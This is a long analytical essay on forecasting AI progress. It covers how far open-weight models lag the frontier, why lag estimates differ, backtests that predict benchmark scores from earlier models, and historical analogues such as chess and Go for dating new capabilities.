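In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the leading models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in score was 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Individual lags varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

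For January to May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at four months and the difference at 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. This is weak evidence that open-weight models had fallen further behind, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and the method had changed. The October figure is an average over score levels. For the May figure, Epoch AI calculated how long ago the frontier was no better than the best open-weight model available on each day, then averaged over days. A lag measured this way grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight release. If one model arrives three months behind and the next takes another three months to appear, the average lag over that period is 4.5 months. Both estimates count statistical ties as catching up. If ties are not counted, the May figure rises to six months, close to the 6.9 months obtained by dividing 8 points by the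 leader's pace.

Lags are often longer for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in cyber capabilities, was 6 to 7 months behind. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the lag in September 2026 was about 7 months. Two estimates use time horizons instead of scores. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months on cyber tasks. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports that Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons and found a lag of 4.4 months.

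Governments have also measured the lag, mainly because a lag in hacking ability gives defenders time to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for models from January to September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had few such exercises.

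The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, science and software as well as cyber tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI had found a longer overall lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI and UK AISI then tested Kimi K3 together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates it significantly below the newest closed models.

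Chinese developers have made most of the best open-weight models since mid-2024, so the lags for Chinese models and open-weight models now largely overlap. The two lags differ in earlier years, when Meta's open-weight models were ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

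Many people who can download an open-weight model can't run it. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. The largest models need far more hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's suggested setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips. Among open-weight models in Mozilla's comparison, the best that would fit on a single chip scored 23 points below the top. A forecast of when a capability will be widely available therefore has to specify the hardware.

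### Why the estimates differ

The same model can lag by very different amounts on different tests. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) calculated lags on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular combined score from a company that tests models. The table compares those lags, and scaling01's figure for Kimi K3 on the same index, with lags on other tests.

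| Open-weight model | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index | Lag on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2.2 months (yaroslavvb) | 8 months overall (Digital Watch), 5 months on short cyber tasks (AISI) |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months (yaroslavvb) | 6 months overall (CAISI), 4 to 7 months in cyber (AISI) |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI (scaling01) |

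Part of the difference comes from the mix of tasks. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese labs have concentrated on both. SPAR (2026), an AI safety research programme, found that the measured gap between the United States and China varies almost fivefold with the choice of metric. It also found that labs' self-reported scores average 5 percentage points above independent ones. This bias is about the same in both countries, so it matters mainly when comparing one lab's self-reported score with an independent score for another.

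Measured lags are much shorter on tests that developers can see in advance. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found lags of 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. Developers of open-weight models may be training more heavily for the public tests, deliberately or not. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, the model scored 91%, the same as Claude Opus 4.8. On an unpublished CAISI test that involves rewriting programs in another language, it scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat the leading closed models on a public benchmark for finding software flaws, but two months later Epoch AI placed it 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities overall.

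The lags measured on private tests may be somewhat too long. To keep their questions secret, some testers run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and hosting faults can lower those models' scores. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open-weight ones. The first model to pass a threshold has often been a little lucky, and more attempts make closed models more likely to pass early by chance, so the measured lag starts too early.

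The measured lag also depends on whether partial success counts. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combined several benchmarks into one score and found that in January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was still 12 points short of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. An updated version of R1 closed the gap that May, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. The 4.3-month lag for the same two labs comes from individual scores that the original R1 did pass.

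Cloutier and colleagues argue against fitting one trend to the whole history. In their account, a closed lab opens a gap with a new approach, followers work out what changed, and the gap closes until the next new approach. They found that catching up took about half as long in each era as in the one before. In the latest era, that of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 surpassed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 surpassed GPT-5.2 after six months. Other data also show gaps reopening, which fits the cycles they describe. But three eras are too few to establish that lags halve each time, especially when the analyst chooses where each era begins and which tests represent it.

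Nearly all these lags measure the time between public releases, although a lab may have had the capability for months before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview at least six weeks before its launch, according to scaling01, who guesses that more thorough safety testing at American labs hides about another month of their lead.

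### The forecast for 3 December 2026

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), published in June 2026 by a writer at the AI vendor Doubleword, plots the backward-looking lag on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero at about 3 December 2026.

Dborin then repeated the calculation on 18 of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks. The average lag barely changed over the period and was just under five months. It shrank from 15 months to one or two on the coding index, but grew moderately on most of the other benchmarks. Dborin concluded that the headline date might well be wrong, and that either forecast could be supported depending on the measure chosen.

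The date looked plausible for a few weeks, until closed labs released new models. In April, the best open-weight models were 6 points behind the leader on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 a score of 57, third among all models, which put it only about a month and a half behind by scaling01's calculation.

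On 3 December itself, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The straight-line forecast was therefore off by about three months, and a forecast of a constant five-month lag would have been off by about two. The comparison is approximate because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in its index since June, and Raschka's figure is not an average over Dborin's 18 benchmarks.

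Scores on individual tests were as uneven as Dborin's breakdown suggested. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a news report on the November release of the model's weights, includes a table of results. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4% and above GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 39.4%, compared with 60.9% for Opus 5.5 and 65.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

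The gap between closed and open-weight models closed and then reopened, according to Mozilla figures reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Closed models were 8 percentage points ahead in January 2024, level with open-weight models in February 2025, and 3.3 points ahead by mid-2026. Extrapolating in a straight line from the first two figures would have put open-weight models well ahead by mid-2026.

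Mozilla estimates that time horizons double every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates hold, open-weight models would close a 4.4-month lag in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. The lag is 4.4/5.5, or 0.8, of a doubling, and open-weight models gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or about 0.075, of a doubling each month. In scaling01's projections, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI. All of these dates assume that followers can keep up their pace once they have no leader to follow.

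### What produces the lags

Leading labs have far more computing power than most of their followers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The essay examines how followers stay within months of the frontier despite this disadvantage.

Followers do some original research, and scarce computing power pushes them to find efficient methods, several of which DeepSeek has published. But the leaders can run more experiments and pay staff more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. According to the essay, followers therefore probably don't innovate faster than leaders.

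Copying an AI system is quicker than inventing one because followers can read published papers, hire researchers from leading labs and infer methods from finished products. Even knowing that something works helps them decide where to direct their effort. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

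The essay supposes that a training run takes three months even for a lab that knows exactly what to do, and most labs need to run experiments first. Kimi K3's six-week lag on the Artificial Analysis index is therefore too short for Moonshot to have started from scratch and copied the model it matched. Moonshot must already have been doing similar work, drawing on its own research or on earlier models.

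Followers can also train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. This takes relatively little data. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) were enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Smaller copies lose more of the original's ability. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 71.5%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. The essay's guess is that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage in computing power but not remove it. On this account, followers can stay close behind for years without overtaking.

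### What could lengthen or shorten them

Leaders can make catching up harder by keeping their best models for their own staff or selected customers, because followers can't distil a model they have no access to. Limits on chip exports could widen the gap in computing power. Leaders may also benefit more from using AI in their own research, since they have better models and more chips to run them on. The lag could shrink if Chinese labs rent or smuggle more chips, or if China eventually makes enough of its own.

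The measured lag can change without any follower becoming more or less capable. If a leader delays a release, followers seem to catch up, and scaling01 thinks this explains much of Kimi K3's apparent success. If a leading lab published the weights of its best model, the open-weight lag would drop to zero that day. Meta and Alibaba have moved towards closed releases, which removes strong candidates from the open-weight group.

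Governments and safety concerns also affect release decisions. Inc. Russia reports that China has required registration for exports of some AI technologies, including open-weight models, since 16 October 2026. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights, and says this made the model weaker at such tasks. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios. The lag in cyber capabilities could therefore grow while the lag in coding stays the same or shrinks.

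### Dating the spread of a capability

Most of these causes involve leaders influencing followers. OpenAI's first reasoning model prompted other labs to build their own, and rival labs may have trained their models on Claude's answers. Leading labs also read what DeepSeek publishes, but a follower's progress depends much more on the leader's than the reverse. This limits what forecasters can predict from a lag.

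If a closed model already has some capability, the forecaster adds the lag to a known date:

date for the follower = date for the leader + lag.

Suppose a closed model first completes month-long software projects in March 2028. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 10 months, they would do so between July 2028 and January 2029. The lags don't help predict the March date. If the closed model took two years longer, open-weight models would probably be delayed by most of that time, but the lags already measured would not change.

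Even a forecast of when a follower will catch up assumes that the next capability will be about as easy to copy as earlier ones. AISI bases its estimated lag of 4 to 7 months on open-weight models that matched closed models released up to February 2026. It cautions that this estimate does not predict whether later open-weight models will match the much larger jumps of April 2026.

A follower's pace is also a poor guide to the leader's. scaling01 found that Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, despite having less computing power. One likely reason is that catching up is easier than making an advance first. If a forecaster uses the followers' gains to predict the leader's next gain, the forecast will probably be too high. The leader's record is a better guide to the follower's progress, though the follower may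 make the same gains at a different speed.

Five labs reached GPT-5's score within nine months of its release. This gives five lags for forecasting how quickly others will match the next leader, although the lags aren't fully independent because the labs share chips and methods. The five labs provide little more than one case for forecasting when any lab will first reach a new level, because they might all have reached that score later if GPT-5 had come out later.

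## Backtests that predict AI scores from earlier models

Only a few dozen AI labs can be compared, but they have released hundreds of models, many of which have been scored on some of the same benchmarks. Researchers therefore often treat each model as a case, pooling models from many developers and using their benchmark scores as features. Forecasters can use this data to estimate how a released model would score on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on. They can also try to predict when a future model will arrive and how it will score, but this is harder and such predictions have been tested far less.

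### One component behind many scores

These backtests usually start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Scores on different benchmarks tend to be correlated, because a model that is strong in mathematics is usually strong in coding and science too. Principal component analysis measures how closely the scores are related. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component, and calculates how much of the variation in the table it accounts for.

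In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto ran this analysis on language models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first component accounted for about 80% of the variation. Ruan's group then used an S-shaped curve to predict a model's score on another task from its leading components. They called the method observational scaling laws. An ordinary scaling law predicts performance from a model's size and training, and finding one usually requires training a series of models. The observational version uses models that others have already trained and tested.

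Later tables are larger and have many gaps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fills 23% of the cells. When they hid some scores and predicted them from the rest, predictions based on two components had the smallest errors. One component tracks general capability. The other separates models that do relatively well on coding and long documents from those that do better at web search and competition mathematics. Two components also explained more than 90% of the variation in blocks of the table with no gaps, but this is weaker evidence than the predictions of hidden scores because the blocks are small. One has only six models, so five components would explain all of its variation.

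Matching is practical for a table with two main components because its effective dimension is low. The distance formula implies that a library of 84 models can supply three neighbours within a distance of 0.3 in up to about 2.8 dimensions.

The main component may partly measure model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. This component explained at least 73% of the variation in scores, and the number of parameters typically accounted for about half of the variation in the component. Matching models on it therefore partly matches them on size. But benchmark scores also contain information that size does not. When Kearns left out one task at a time and predicted it for new models, the average squared error was 1.47 using components and 3.56 using size alone. Kearns's own statistical model, which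 separates size from ability, reduced the error to 1.16, but the improvement over components was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

### Filling in a model's missing scores

In 2024, Qiyuan Zhang and three co-authors applied collaborative filtering to benchmark scores. Film websites use this method to predict whether a customer will like a film, based on the ratings of customers with similar tastes. In the invented table below, nobody has run the science test on the target model.

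| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Q | 58 | 74 | 69 |
| R | 30 | 35 | 50 |
| Target | 61 | 72 | ? |

The distance between two models is the square root of their average squared difference on the tests both have taken. It is 1.6 for P, 2.5 for Q and 34 for R, so the two nearest neighbours are P and Q, and the predicted science score is the average of their science scores, 67. A straight line fitted to all three models, relating the science score to the average of the other two scores, gives 67.5.

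The methods differ more when the target is ahead of every model in the library. If the target had scored 80 in coding and 90 in mathematics, its nearest neighbours would still be P and Q, so the nearest-neighbour prediction would still be 67, while the line would predict 77. The line can predict a score above the highest in the library, but only by assuming that the pattern continues.

Most methods researchers use on AI scores, like a fitted line, apply one pattern to all the models. Examples are principal components and matrix completion, which fills in the whole table of scores at once from a few shared factors. Like nearest-neighbour methods, they assume that models with similar known scores will have similar unknown ones. But they don't select the most similar models, so their accuracy is only indirect evidence for forecasting from analogues.

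Some studies use true nearest-neighbour methods. *N²* (2025) used them to fill in missing scores in a table of 15 open models and 57 subject tests, and recovered the spread of scores across prompts even with 30% of the entries missing. *SimBA* (2025) compared nearest neighbours with regression and small neural networks, and found that the neural networks consistently did worst.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a larger comparison, with 12 methods and seven ways of rescaling the scores. They hid half of each model's scores and made about 20,000 predictions with each combination. Their nearest-neighbour method used the same distance as the invented example and averaged three to ten models. No version of it was among the 15 most accurate combinations. The method they chose, a form of matrix completion called BenchPress, had a median error of 4.6 points. It adds up four parts:

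predicted score = overall level + model's offset + benchmark's offset + correction from two factors.

The calculation uses rescaled scores and converts the answer back at the end.

In the same study, GPT-5.5 predicted each hidden score after seeing the results of the five models most correlated with the target. With the names of models and benchmarks removed, its median error was 4.7 points, almost the same as BenchPress's. With the names included, the error fell to 3.5 points, but GPT-5.5 may have remembered some published scores. Results from a few well-chosen models can therefore be nearly as useful for prediction as the whole table, at least when they are combined with something more flexible than a plain average.

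### Predicting scores for new releases

Hiding random scores is an easy test, because the table still contains models released after the target. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also ran a backtest on 27 models released after DeepSeek-R1, up to GPT-5.1. They predicted each model's scores using only models released before it and a few of its own scores.

| Known scores for the new model | Median error in points |
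|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 |
| 5 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 2.57 |

The last figure understates the error because the calculation counts each known score as a perfect prediction. If ten of a model's 40 published scores are known, about two-thirds of the 30 real predictions would have larger errors than the median. The distortion is smaller with five known scores, so an error of about five points is a fairer summary.

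Removing close matches, meaning models whose scores had a correlation of 0.95 or more with the target's, made the prediction errors larger. For the newest third of models, a library from the middle third gave better predictions than one from the oldest third. Removing the developer's other models had a weaker effect that narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance. A forecaster predicting a new model's untested scores should therefore look for recent models with similar scores, whichever lab they come from.

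A single known score is much less useful. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) used 34 models to predict scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, from scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The fitted line is

GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4,

with a 95% prediction interval of 16.2 points either way. For a model that fixes 70% of the bugs, the prediction is 82%, but anything from 66% to 98% would be unsurprising. Anthropic's models averaged 6.9 points below the line, so a forecaster might have subtracted that much from the prediction for the company's next model. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after the study had fixed its data, was 2.9 points above the line.

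*CollabEval* (2026) predicts a new model's results on individual questions from those of related models, then corrects for bias by running the new model on a random sample of the questions. If the predictions imply a score of 70% but are 4 points too high on average on the sample, the corrected estimate is 66%. This correction requires a model that already exists and can answer the sample questions, so it can't be applied to a forecast about next year's model.

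### Models from the same family

Developers often release several sizes of a model with similar training. Family-specific methods use the smaller ones to predict the larger. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, give each model four skills, roughly mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning. Each skill is

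skill = family's starting level + effect of model size and training data.

Size and data have the same effect in every family, but the starting level differs. If a small model does better than its size and data would suggest, the predictions for larger models in its family are higher.

In work revised in 2026, Cai and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the scores of 285 AI models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. They then predicted the scores of about ten models they had left out of the data, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, although the data did include smaller models from the same families. Nearly all the scores fell inside the 95% prediction intervals, but the intervals for GPQA and one other reasoning benchmark were wide. They also found that mathematics depended more on the amount of training data and common sense more on model size, so the best earlier model to compare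 with for one skill may be a poor choice for another.

The method uses a smaller model from the same family as a kind of analogue, but adjusts its score using a pattern from all 170 families, so it is not a nearest-neighbour method. The test held models out by size and family, not by date. It therefore shows how well the method predicts a larger version of a known model, but is weak evidence about a new generation with a different training method.

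### How the ECI joins different tests

Models released years apart often have no benchmarks in common. Ho and colleagues put them on one scale through models that were scored on both older and newer benchmarks. The following invented example uses their equation for a benchmark score and gives both benchmarks a slope of 1.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | – |
| Y | 73% | 27% |
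| Z | – | 50% |

Y's score of 73% on the old test means its capability is 1 unit above that test's difficulty, and its score of 27% on the new test means its capability is 1 unit below that test's difficulty. The new test is therefore 2 units harder. X's capability equals the old test's difficulty and Z's equals the new test's, so Z is 2 units more capable than X, even though they were never scored on the same test. If Y had seen the old test's questions during training, its score on that test would be too high, and the comparison would exaggerate the difference between X and Z.

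The original version of the index had many such links. It used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and excluded models with three or fewer scores. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so Ho and colleagues fixed one benchmark's difficulty at 0. They also fixed its slope at 1 to set the scale's unit. The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place because most models score close to zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think the difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are probably too high.

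To extrapolate, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the capabilities of frontier models. Its slope is 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They project a rise of 1.65 units by October 2028. Across the slope's 95% interval, that rise would take 2.5 to 3.7 years, so even if the trend never changes, it could come anytime from spring 2028 to summer 2029. They also converted the projected capability into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

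This forecast takes its scale from earlier models and its date from a trend. In a backtest, a line fitted to data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Ho and colleagues chose that cutoff as a hard case because reasoning models arrived immediately afterwards and then set every new record. One backtest over one year is limited evidence, but it shows that the error from a major change in method was modest at first.

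### Six ways to predict a future score

Pimpale and colleagues tested forecasts of future models more systematically. Their library was 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, with scores on six benchmarks that cover mathematics, science, reasoning and following instructions. Each forecast began with either a release date or the amount of computing power used in training. Two of the six methods went straight from that number to a benchmark score, using an S-shaped curve. The other four first predicted the model's general capability and then converted it into a score:

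capability = c × (date or computing power) + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × capability + b))).

Pimpale and colleagues measured capability by either the first principal component or a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The rating works like a chess rating and rises when people prefer a model's answers.

The backtests used an expanding window. The researchers ordered the models by release date and split them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth. The table gives the typical error for frontier models; an error of 0.1 is ten percentage points.

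| Route to the score | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the first principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Adding the principal component to a forecast based on date reduced its error from 12.5 points to 8.2. One likely reason is that the second step, which relates capability to benchmark score, can use data from every model, including those well behind the frontier that provide little information about how fast it is moving.

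The ranking is less certain than it appears, because few models in each group were at the frontier and some test periods lasted only two months. The errors are noisy, so the method with the lowest of the six would probably have a higher error on new data. The poor result for predicting from computing power through the Chatbot Arena rating may also be partly noise, since both methods that used the principal component did better than predicting directly.

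A related test in the same study nearly separates the two tasks. When Pimpale and colleagues already knew a model's principal component from its other benchmarks, their error in predicting the remaining benchmark was 6.8 points, compared with 8.2 points when they knew only the release date and had to predict the component first. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers all models and the second only frontier models. The gap would probably widen over longer periods, because errors in predicted capability grow with time, but none of these tests looked years ahead.

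### The forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast how well models would perform as agents, which use tools and work through tasks in many steps. They predicted Chatbot Arena ratings from release dates, then predicted scores from those ratings. They chose this method because most leading models had a rating, but many lacked the benchmark results needed to compute a principal component. The low forecasts assume a simple agent program with three tools, and the high ones assume the best publicly known agent.

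| Benchmark | Low forecast for January 2026 | High forecast for January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | 55% | 66% |

They also forecast 0.73 on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks on which 1 is the score of a human expert.

A single published score can't show whether these forecasts were right, because scores depend heavily on the agent program. In the original data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs with the simple program and 62.2% with the best public one, a difference almost as large as the gap between the two forecasts. A score of 75% would be 21 points above the low forecast and 12 points below the high one. Developers had put little effort into specialised agents for Cybench by early 2025, so a score above 66% on that benchmark could come from better models or from better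 agent programs.

The benchmarks have also changed. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) records corrections, method changes and evidence of contamination across a group of benchmarks that includes SWE-bench. Contamination occurs when models see test questions during training, which can raise their scores without making them better at the work. A fair check would therefore use the 2025 version of each benchmark, the same simple agent for the low forecast, and problems that the newer models had not seen.

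The forecasts also went well beyond the backtests, which used open models answering benchmark questions, mostly over short periods. The forecasts were for leading models, many of them closed, doing long tasks almost a year later. Pimpale and colleagues expected their forecasts to be too cautious because nearly all their data came from before reasoning models, and the ECI backtest from September 2024 was indeed too cautious.

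Dates were even less certain than scores. With the best agents, the forecast date for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified was around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. With the simple agent, the date was January 2028, almost two years later. The central forecast for a model matching the human expert on RE-Bench was December 2026, with an interval of nearly eight years, from August 2025 to May 2033.

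### How many cases the records contain

Costa checked whether public records would support forecasts of this kind, using data on 62 AI models up to 12 August 2026. A forecaster needs each model's training compute (the computing power used to train it) to match the models, and its time horizon to compare them, but only seven of the 62 have both figures.

| | Models | With a training compute estimate | With a METR time horizon | With both |
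|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

Only seven of the 62 cases in the library, about a ninth, are therefore usable. With a single feature, the distance formula puts the third-nearest case at about 0.05 when there are 62 cases and at about 0.43 when there are seven. The seven are also a poor sample. None is open-weight, so they can't be used to test whether open-weight models follow the same pattern. The newest cases are missing because none of the closed models from 2026 in the audit has a compute estimate. Filling the gaps with average values would treat them as random, but they depend on what developers choose to disclose.

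The 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit are not fully independent, because 52 of them (73%) come from METR's time horizon programme. Costa calculates an effective number of sources by squaring each source's share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. This gives 1.85, although 16 sources appear in the records. The audit probably counts each of METR's 26 models twice, once for its time horizon at 50% success and once at 80%, since that would give exactly 52 results. If METR's tasks favour one kind of model, that bias affects all 52 results.

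Zeng and Papailiopoulos's 84 models come from 13 companies, and five of those companies made three-quarters of the models. Applying the same calculation to developers gives an effective number of about 7.5. This makes little difference when predicting a missing score, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants 84 separate examples of how AI labs progress.

Changes to a test can also distort a library. METR revised its time horizon tasks, and Costa compared seven models that had results on both versions. One doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Models that doubled their horizon every six months on the old version would seem to double it every five months on the new one, and a forecaster who mixed the two versions could mistake this difference for faster progress. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference between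 versions would take roughly 23 to 31 models with results on both.

Costa's sample is not a full list of AI models, and companies may hold much better records privately. Outsiders can still predict a released model's missing scores, because this doesn't require data on training compute or time horizons. But they must rely on public results, and *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* notes that labs report most frontier scores themselves. Forecasts of unreleased models are harder to support. Pimpale and colleagues avoided the missing compute figures by using release dates, which are nearly always public. However, their method gives the same forecast for two labs that release models on the same day, however different their recent progress has been.

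## What earlier AI systems and other technologies suggest about dates

The scores in these backtests came from tasks that models could already attempt. It is harder to predict when AI will gain a capability that no system has yet, so forecasters have looked for analogues in other tasks on which machines overtook people, in other technologies, and in the human brain.

### From beginner to best human

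Chess programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best human players, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by AI Impacts, a group that researches trends in AI. It counts from 1957, when a program played at about 800 on the Elo scale of chess ratings, to 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and the best human 2851.

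AI took at least 30 years to cross the range of human performance in Go (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*) and about 38 years in draughts (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*). It took about 21 years in StarCraft, a video game (Korzekwa, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*). The shortest time was three years, for recognising what is in a photograph (AI Impacts, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*).

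The last column of the table uses each history as the only comparison for a hypothetical task on which AI reached beginner level in 2025.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between | Forecast for the invented task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | 2028 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 | 2046 |
| Go | 1987 or earlier | 2017 | At least 30 | 2055 or later |
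| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | 2063 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 | 2074 |

The forecast varies by 46 years depending on which analogue is chosen. Using all five as a reference class gives a median of 2055, but four of them are games. The fifth, image recognition, is also the only task where machines' progress to mastery took place entirely after about 2010, when Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) dates a sharp change in the growth of AI training runs. A forecaster who thinks that change matters therefore has only one case to use.

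The dates also depend on which milestones count as the start and end. Image recognition took 17 years instead of three if the count starts in 1998, when researchers developed an early image classifier. Ending the count for chess at Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 shortens the total by nine years. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives two very different figures for Go. Programs took about 20 years to get from losing to children, even with a large head start, to beating the world's best players, but only six months to get from never having beaten a professional to beating a world champion.

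The human levels also differ between cases. The StarCraft program beat a strong professional, not the best player. For images, the beginner level is the median score of five people, and the top level is the better of two trained annotators' scores. The summary of Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* says programs took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it at detecting this eye disease, but the dates it gives run from 1996 to 2016. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out that for some tasks, researchers have compared programs only with experts, so nobody knows when the programs passed beginners.

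### From first progress to saturation

Benchmarks give a finer record than two milestones, but their scores follow an S-shaped curve. They rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the benchmark saturates, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a frontier that gains g points a year takes

2 ln 9 / (α × g)

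years to go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark with slope α. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is about 18 months for ARC-AGI, with its slope of 0.21, and nearly four years for WeirdML, with its slope of 0.08. These are the times the formula implies at a steady pace. A new training method could shorten them.

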